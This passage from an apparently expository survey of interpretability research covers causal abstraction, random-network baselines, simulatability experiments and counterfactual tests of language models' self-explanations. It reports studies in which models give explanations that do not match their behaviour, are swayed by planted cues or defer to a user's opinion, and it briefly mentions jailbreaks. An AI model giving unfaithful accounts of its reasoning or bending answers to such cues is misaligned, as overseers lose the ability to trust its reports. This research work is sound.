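Even a demanding test may not leave only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search extensively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

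Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for circuits, which are parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where the algorithms' steps might be. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

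These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in a different place. But the two algorithms reach the answer by different steps, and both passed the causal test perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number no longer clearly fell after four gates.

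Large language models differ greatly from these networks, so the problem may not carry over to them. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its small final layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

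### What if the mapping can be anything?

Sutter and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that causal abstraction becomes trivial if researchers don't restrict the mapping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites them as finding that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for networks with random weights.

The rental network shows how a mapping can do this. The income account failed when the investigator had to find Q in unit v. Suppose the investigator may instead use any mapping between the algorithm's variables and the joint values of u and v, including a lookup table. The three applications have three different values of a and three of Q, giving nine combinations. For each, the investigator records values of u and v that add up to the score the algorithm predicts. For example, the algorithm predicts that giving the first applicant the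 second applicant's Q of −1.5 will produce a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the table sets u to −1 and v to 1.5, which the network adds to output 0.5.

With this table, the income account matches the network on all six pairs, and its IIA rises from 0.33 to 1. The network has not changed and still never calculates b + c, since the investigator did that sum when writing the table.

Restricting the mapping so that each variable has its own unit would exclude the table, but it would also exclude real mechanisms that are spread over many units. Distributed Alignment Search, which Méloux and colleagues describe, lets several units represent one variable together and looks for a good mapping using gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. Researchers often assume that networks represent features linearly, as directions in their internal activity. If a network stores something in another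 form, a linear mapping will miss it, but a mapping flexible enough to find it may also find things that aren't there. A high IIA is therefore evidence for the algorithm and the restriction on mappings together, so researchers need a separate reason to believe the restriction.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis used many statistical tests and did not correct for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks can similarly return convincing findings about networks that have learned nothing.

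It proposes comparing the trained network with copies whose weights are random. Researchers apply the same method to both and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (number of random copies + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely produce a finding this strong. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

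The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's internal activity. Each experiment used 100 random copies. In one, probes judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, using the activity of BERT, an older language model, on 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Even a random network can pass on information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe may just learn that certain words are common in negative reviews.

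In another experiment, probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment tested Pythia-160m, a small language model, for geographical knowledge by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear. Pythia seems to learn something about geography in those layers, but comparing the results with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

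These experiments support the paper's case against careless probing, but they don't test interventions. For causal methods, the paper relies on other studies, including those by Méloux's and Sutter's teams. The comparison with random networks also can't distinguish between two explanations of a trained network if both beat the random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the deeper problem. It calls an interpretability task identifiable if the evidence singles out one best explanation, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

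To expose such problems, the paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. These choices can decide the result. In the rental example, changing any one of them gave the income account a perfect score: testing only people without missed payments, allowing a lookup table, or comparing decisions instead of scores. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain their findings are and include every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one.

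### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They sort the evidence and the claims by Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests, which some users get around with prompts called jailbreaks.

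| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at one layer predicts whether the model refuses | People can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing that activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
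| A specific change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered | The change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

The first row matters most to researchers who use probes. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent language, that affects both the activity and the refusal. The activity would then predict refusal without causing it.

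Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to common methods. A sparse autoencoder can find a compact description of a network's activity without showing that the description is unique. Software that writes descriptions of features can predict when a feature will be active, but this doesn't establish what the feature causes. Removing a circuit can show that it affects the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

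Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic about a single run of a network. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can repeat experiments on a network exactly and intervene wherever they like, so they can rerun the same prompt with a specified change. It is harder to establish what the change meant. If positive reviews in the data are always about comedies and negative ones about horror films, rerunning the network won't show whether a feature represents the verdict or the genre. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

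### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about Distributed Alignment Search. Critics objected that the method's interventions might activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Its defenders answered, in part, that people could still use the explanation to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute was resolved once the two sides' aims were clear. They also note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

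Explanations can also differ harmlessly in detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who must guarantee that a model is safe may need more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. But differences in detail don't explain the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed and still found conflicting algorithms.

Others hold that each network implements one particular algorithm, and that researchers should try to recover it. In one sense this must be true, because the weights determine every step of the calculation, but researchers can simplify those steps in more than one way. Preferring the simplest explanation won't always settle which simplification to choose. In the network with units A and B, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B are equally small, and each reproduces the output when everything else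 is set to zero.

More interventions can sometimes decide between competing explanations. If the investigator sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. New tests of this kind can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in this example the investigator already knew where to intervene. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions in a large network is an open problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to justify causally whatever an explanation leaves out, and testing each explanation against several criteria.

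Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they agree about everything people will use them for, as the two formulations of mechanics do. The A-only and B-only circuits give the same output on every ordinary input, but they imply different outputs when A is switched off. An engineer who trusted the A-only circuit would then expect the output to always be 0, but the network would still produce 1 through B.

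## Is a system interpretable when people can predict what it will do?

Some authors define interpretability by people's ability to predict what a system will do. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The textbook chapter *Interpretability* paraphrases this as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". The paraphrase leaves out efficiency and makes interpretability a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no condition.

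It also replaces "method" with "model", although Kim and colleagues were not testing a model that makes decisions. Their method summarises a large dataset with a few typical examples, called prototypes, and a few atypical ones, called criticisms. In a pilot study, four men had to assign new pictures of animals to the right group. For each question, they saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 56% with all the images and 55% with a random selection. But they were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. We can't tell from the definition which of these two methods is more interpretable, because it gives no way to weigh accuracy against speed.

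In a journal-club talk named after the paper *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) listed the pilot's tiny number of participants among his questions. The pilot also couldn't show whether people can predict a system's mistakes, because participants predicted which group an animal really belonged to.

Lipton's simulatability is stricter than Kim and colleagues' definition because it requires a person to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A housing adviser who has seen hundreds of Model A's decisions might predict new ones quickly and correctly without knowing the formula. Her predictions would satisfy Kim and colleagues' definition but not Lipton's.

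*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the work needed to get a single output. Suppose Model B is a list of thousands of postcodes, each marked "approve" or "refuse". Nobody could hold the whole list in mind, but anyone could look up one applicant's postcode.

### Predicting a new case and predicting a change

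One definition popular with practitioners is that interpretability is how far people can predict what will happen "given a change in input or algorithmic parameters". Gall (2018) gives this definition in *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability*, an article he wrote while working for the technical publisher Packt. He offers it as another way of saying that people can observe cause and effect in a system.

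The definition is more demanding if people must also predict the effects of changes to a model's parameters. An applicant who knows only that an income of 4,000 would have been enough can predict the effect of a pay rise. But if the agency raised Model A's threshold from 4 to 5, the applicant couldn't work out that they would need 6,000 without knowing the formula.

Experiments with people have mostly tested changes to inputs, using Doshi-Velez and Kim's tasks of forward simulation (predicting the output for a new input) and counterfactual simulation (reasoning about a changed one). Researchers have set the counterfactual task in two ways. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) keeps close to the original proposal: the person changes one feature of an input x, giving x′, and succeeds if

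f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In the other version, the experimenter chooses x′ and the person predicts f(x′), which can require more exact knowledge. Someone with only a vague idea that higher income helps under Model A could reverse the first applicant's refusal by suggesting an income of 10,000. But predicting that 3,900 is too little and 4,000 is enough requires knowing where the threshold lies.

Suppose the adviser believes that Model B works like Model A. She predicts Model B's decisions on the 100 past applicants and gets 95 right. The experimenter then adds a year to the first applicant's rental history without changing the postcode. The adviser calculates a score of 5.5 and predicts approval, but Model B still refuses. She will make the same mistake whenever a change to history, missed payments or income moves the score across the threshold.

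When only the postcode changes, she will always predict that the decision stays the same. If the experimenter picks new postcodes that reverse half of Model B's decisions, she will be right about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Forward simulation can also use changed inputs, so it could have exposed her error if the test had included enough applicants on whom the models disagree. Changing one feature at a time has the advantage of separating features that usually go together in past cases.

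### Can people run a simple model by hand?

Researchers have no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people and counted their correct answers to multiple-choice questions about formulas. It notes that an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's outputs. Other researchers control a model's size instead of testing people. Billa and colleagues, for example, limited the depth of their decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, to keep them simulatable.

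In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can run such models. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Like Model A, a logistic regression adds up weighted features, but it then converts the total into a probability. The features were meaningless quantities labelled with letters, so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject.

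For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that set out every multiplication and addition. They then answered a "what if" question about a slightly changed input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks to fill in for the new calculation. Someone guessing would have had a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
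|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did better than guessing on every task except the "what if" question about the network. The tree was clearly the easiest of the three models. The regression was easier than the network on the changed input, but on the original input the difference could have been due to chance.

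These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to follow than networks. But even these models are far from easy to follow. More than a third of participants got the regression wrong, though it had at most five features and they could see the whole calculation. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the task, so the scores may reflect the worksheets as much as the models.

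They also tried to predict difficulty by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an output. The count can vary greatly between inputs to the same model. One of their trees needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. The trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on networks that needed more than about 100 operations, but no other type of model in the study needed that many, so the cause could be either the number of operations or the type of model.

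Slack and colleagues also describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with a total of 900 participants, on sets of if-then rules. More complicated rules slowed people down but had no significant connection with their accuracy. A test that only counted right answers would not have detected the difference in speed, which is a good reason to keep "efficiently" in the definition.

### Do explanations improve people's predictions?

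Nobody can work through a large network by hand, so researchers have asked whether explanations help people predict what one will do. Early tests had a basic flaw, because some explanations include the output that people are supposed to predict. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around a single input and reports the predicted output along with the features that influenced it.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to avoid this. They trained neural networks to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions of the networks' outputs.

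For forward simulation, the students went through four stages:

1. They studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs on new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

For counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half the edits changed the model's output. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which meant students couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer instead of the model's.

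The researchers compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar past case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the output. The fourth method, a composite, combined LIME with these three. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy in percentage points and groups the same predictions first by type of data and then by task.

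| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped, so these two successes are fairly weak evidence. The failures are weak evidence too, because the margins of error were around ten points either way and the experiment was too small to rule out useful effects.

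One of the failures shows that an explanation for this task needs to cover the edited review as well as the original. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the model judged it negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it gave the students no guidance about the edited one. After the students saw explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were right.

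The same thing can happen with a perfectly accurate rule about Model A. One such rule is that anyone with one year of history and an income of 3,000 will be refused, whatever their payment record. The first applicant could read this rule and still not know whether an income of 3,500 would be enough, because the rule only describes when the decision stays the same.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions, but they didn't rule out a connection. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

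Researchers still use these tasks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to study descriptive accuracy. Its participants learned to predict how a classifier would label plots of a quantity over time. A heatmap marked the part of each plot that supposedly decided the label. Depending on the group, the heatmap overlapped with the part that actually decided it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Hase and Bansal compared whole methods, which differ in many ways at once. Varying only the heatmap's correctness lets researchers measure how far an explanation can depart from the model before people get worse at predicting the model.

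### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

One might expect people to notice a model's errors more easily if they can predict what it will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

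The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, some could see the model's weights and others could not. Another group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

After practising on ten apartments, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

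As expected, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. On unusual apartments, participants who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its mistakes than those who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes because the extra information distracted them from the apartment itself. Their second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the US average and got much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a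 note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

A letting officer could make a similar mistake with Model A. Suppose an applicant has no rental history because they owned a home for twenty years. An officer busy checking the arithmetic might confirm that the score is below 4 and correctly predict the model's decision, but miss a reason to overrule it, which is that the formula ignores home ownership.

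People did predict the simple, visible model better, so this result doesn't count against defining interpretability by prediction. It does show that testing whether people can predict a model can't replace testing whether they use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that interpretability can't be measured directly, and recommend testing separately each thing that people need to do with a model.

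### Can people predict a system without knowing why it acts?

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they take it as a sign that a person understands why a model gives its outputs. Gall doesn't require this understanding for interpretability. He says that people can discern how a system behaves "without necessarily knowing why", just as pupils can see what happens in a school experiment before they learn the chemistry behind it. He uses "explainability" for an account of the system's internal mechanics.

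The adviser's 95 correct predictions favour Gall, because she was wrong about every feature that Model B uses. People can also predict an accurate model just by working out the right answer. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that an explanation can therefore help people predict a model even if the method that produced it uses no information about the model's internals. A leaflet on which tenants tend to pay their rent could help people predict any good screening model. Hase and Bansal use an equal mix of right and wrong outputs, so people can't predict the model well just by working out the right answers.

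Another shortcut is to compare a new case with similar past ones. *ALMANACS* tries to prevent this by testing predictions on inputs that differ from the earlier examples. Counterfactual simulation can also prevent it if the changes to the input disrupt the patterns in past cases.

Perfect predictions for every possible input would not reveal everything about a mechanism. Someone who can predict every score of the small rental network from the previous section may still accept the income account over the history account, which is the true one, because both fit every score.

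The mistake would matter only if someone changed the network. Suppose an engineer doubles the weight on unit u, so the output becomes 2u + v. The second applicant has no history points, a penalty of −3 and 1.5 income points. Since u contains the penalty, the new score is 2 × (−3) + 1.5 = −4.5. Someone who thought u held only the history points would take u to be zero for this applicant and expect the score to stay at −1.5.

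Whether this counts against the definition depends on who is making the prediction. An applicant can't alter the network, so they lose nothing by having the wrong account of its internal steps, but an engineer who plans to alter it needs the right one. Gall's definition is therefore stronger than his remark about not knowing why suggests, because it mentions parameters, and people can predict the effects of some changes inside a system only if they know how its parts work together.

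### Can people understand a system too large to run in their heads?

The opposite objection is that people can understand a system whose outputs they can't predict. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay for AI safety researchers, gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations. Programmers know exactly how it works. But if simulatability means that a person can reach the same decisions in reasonable time, anyone who could simulate a strong version could play as well as it does. A powerful search program would then count as uninterpretable simply because it plays better than people.

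The essay proposes separating decision simulatability, which is roughly Lipton's notion, from theory simulatability. To test theory simulatability, a person studies an algorithm for a few hours and then has to carry it out with only a pen and blank paper, with no time limit. Someone could do this after studying tree search, but not after studying a large network's weights, because they would no longer have the weights and wouldn't know what the network does with them.

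Commenters found the boundary hard to draw. One pointed out that people couldn't remember a large decision tree either, although many researchers call trees interpretable. Model B's list of postcodes raises the same difficulty, because its procedure takes seconds to learn but nobody could carry it out from memory. Another commenter argued that a person who had the training data could rebuild a neural network by following the training algorithm. The essay's author replied that this would make the training procedure transparent, not the resulting model, but accepted that the definition was imprecise and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better phrase.

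A commenter also challenged the claim that people can't simulate a system that outperforms them, because training might produce a very simple rule that nobody had thought of but that people could easily follow. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests show that a model can be short enough to follow even when a computer had to find it.

The distinction is still useful because it separates knowing a procedure from having the time and memory to carry it out. It also weakens Slack and colleagues' claim that a model isn't locally interpretable if people fail the study's two tasks, since some participants may have understood the model's steps but made an arithmetic mistake. But understanding a model's parts is not enough. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), a study of image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, warns that people may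 understand each comparison without understanding the final decision. A model might classify a picture correctly using examples unrelated to it.

Under a definition by prediction, a large system can be interpretable if people don't always have to predict its exact output. The 2020 survey on formulas asked people how a formula's result would behave as one variable moved within a range, which they could sometimes answer without calculating the result. Lipton's linear model with ten thousand features is too long for anyone to work through, but someone who sees that its weight on income is positive can predict that a pay rise alone will never lower an applicant's score.

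## Do explanations help predict a language model when its input is changed?

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer. If the letting agency used a chatbot to screen tenants, the chatbot could write every applicant a fluent explanation at almost no cost. But the same network would generate both the decision and the explanation, and the explanation might not describe how the network reached the decision. Researchers often judge such explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one output lets an observer predict the model's output on a changed input.

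### How the test works

The experiment usually has five steps:

1. The model receives an input x, gives an answer and explains it.
2. The experimenter changes the input to x′.
3. An observer sees x, the model's answer and x′, and predicts how the model will answer x′.
4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The model answers x′, and the experimenter marks both predictions.

Over many inputs,

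gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose the agency's chatbot refuses the first applicant and explains that an income of 3,000 is too low. The experimenter writes 100 changed versions of the application, with different incomes, rental histories and numbers of missed payments. An observer predicts 70 of the chatbot's decisions correctly without the explanation and 79 with it, a net gain of 9 percentage points. With the explanation, the observer might have corrected 15 wrong predictions and changed 6 right ones to wrong ones.

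An observer who already gets 90 right can't gain more than 10 points. To allow for this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

In the example this is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. An observer who improved from 90 to 93 would have the same normalised gain.

Changing the input also makes it harder for the observer to read the answer in the explanation, which was possible in some early tests.

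### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for explanations in ordinary language. Under its rules, observers predict a model's answer only if the explanation, combined with common knowledge, implies one. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, observers can infer that it will say pigs can use them. If it explains instead that omnivores can eat meat, observers can't infer what it will say about pigs and chopsticks, so they leave that question out.

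Let C be the set of changed inputs for which an observer can infer an answer, h(x′) the inferred answer, and f(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = (number of inputs in C for which h(x′) = f(x′)) / (number of inputs in C),

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs in C.

One way to measure similarity is by the words that two questions share. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it helps answer more varied questions. High precision alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the chatbot explains that it refuses anyone with one year of history, no missed payments and an income of exactly 3,000. If this is true, the explanation has perfect precision, but observers can use it only for applications almost identical to the original.

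Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of general knowledge. With people as observers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no. Its explanation for the first answer was sensible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted a yes.

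How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, where 1 would be perfect). Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of might not make those explanations more precise. Precision was also unrelated to generality.

These models are now old. The study also had no test without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Observers might have done nearly as well by assuming that similar questions get the same answer. But the explanations did affect predictions. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

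### Who chooses the changes?

An explanation can help predict the effect of a change only if it is relevant to that change, so the result depends on which changes the experimenter picks. Mayne and colleagues took their changes from seven real datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a short description. A model might have to judge whether a man in his forties with chest pain had heart disease. The changed input was another case that differed in at most two features.

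The study tested 18 models, from families including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of inputs, with five language models as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% of the possible improvement for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

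Mayne and colleagues used real cases to avoid problems with earlier experiments. Earlier experimenters had inserted random words or asked a language model to make edits, which can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patient details. Most had also changed only one thing at a time, which doesn't test whether an explanation captures how features work together. If the change is too large, observers also need to know what other information the model would use. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. This shows how the model compares weights, but an observer still can't tell whether its output will be that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

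Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, got a much less favourable result with a different kind of change. They started with prompts, mostly from real conversations, that had led a model to behave unexpectedly. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the investigator renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

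Karvonen and colleagues had five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, neither of which had special training for the task, did not help any of the observers.

Karvonen and colleagues think the type of task may explain why their results differ from Mayne's. A model that judges heart disease from a short list of features can mention the usual risk factors, which probably affected its answer. To explain the programming mistake, Gemma would have had to recognise that two names had misled it, even though it had not noticed the mistake.

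Even small differences in how a question is reworded can affect how well people predict a model's answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared seven ways of changing StrategyQA questions. In three, a different language model wrote new questions. In the other four, the researchers edited the originals, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or adding an "if" clause that reversed an assumption. Before seeing any explanation, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to 82% of the questions with altered quantifiers but 36% of those with "if" clauses. An experimenter could make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different edits.

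### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can train models to write more informative explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An observer model used the reasoning to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicted correctly. Training then made the model more likely to write the versions that led to correct predictions and less likely to write those that didn't.

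Some of the changes involved planted cues, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The original input contained the cue and the changed input did not, so the observer had to judge from the reasoning whether the cue had altered the answer. Hase and Potts scored the observer by

√(share of altered answers it detects × share of unaltered answers it recognises as unaltered).

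An observer can't score well on this measure by always saying that the cue changed the answer, or by never saying so. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the observer detected 12% of altered answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false alarm rate below 3%. In one example, the model judged whether someone had been wrong to eat a spouse's donut. After training, it wrote that it would normally say yes but would defer to the user, who thought the answer was no.

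The results for more general changes were far weaker. A language model wrote related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least", and Hase and Potts kept those on which the observer and the model disagreed. Training improved predictions by only about two points. The reasoning became more helpful on two sets of questions, while on two others the model's answers became easier to predict even without it. Training on cues did not improve results on the general changes, or vice versa.

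Training also did little to improve scores on cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Another model, Qwen3-235B, improved from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence, which would be more useful to someone looking for that influence than to a tenant who doesn't know what to look for.

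Karvonen and colleagues trained models on more varied examples, 21,780 for Qwen3-8B and 33,922 for Qwen3.5-397B, to reproduce the investigators' findings about what had caused the models' behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and these were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so correct claims could improve their accuracy less and false claims could reduce it more.

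Training on the same data worked better when the models only had to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. After this training, both models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. A chatbot might therefore learn to answer "Would you approve this applicant with an income of 4,000?" more reliably than "Why did you refuse?" But the agency can answer the first question by changing the income and running the chatbot again, so it needs an explanation mainly when nobody knows which change to try.

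### Observers who don't need the explanation

Weak observers generally have more room to improve. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 points and that of the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15. However, these observers could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. The table shows how much this scoring rule mattered in one case, where GPT-3.5 Turbo used GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning to help predict GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 had also written the changed questions.

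| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, of those attempted | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct, of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

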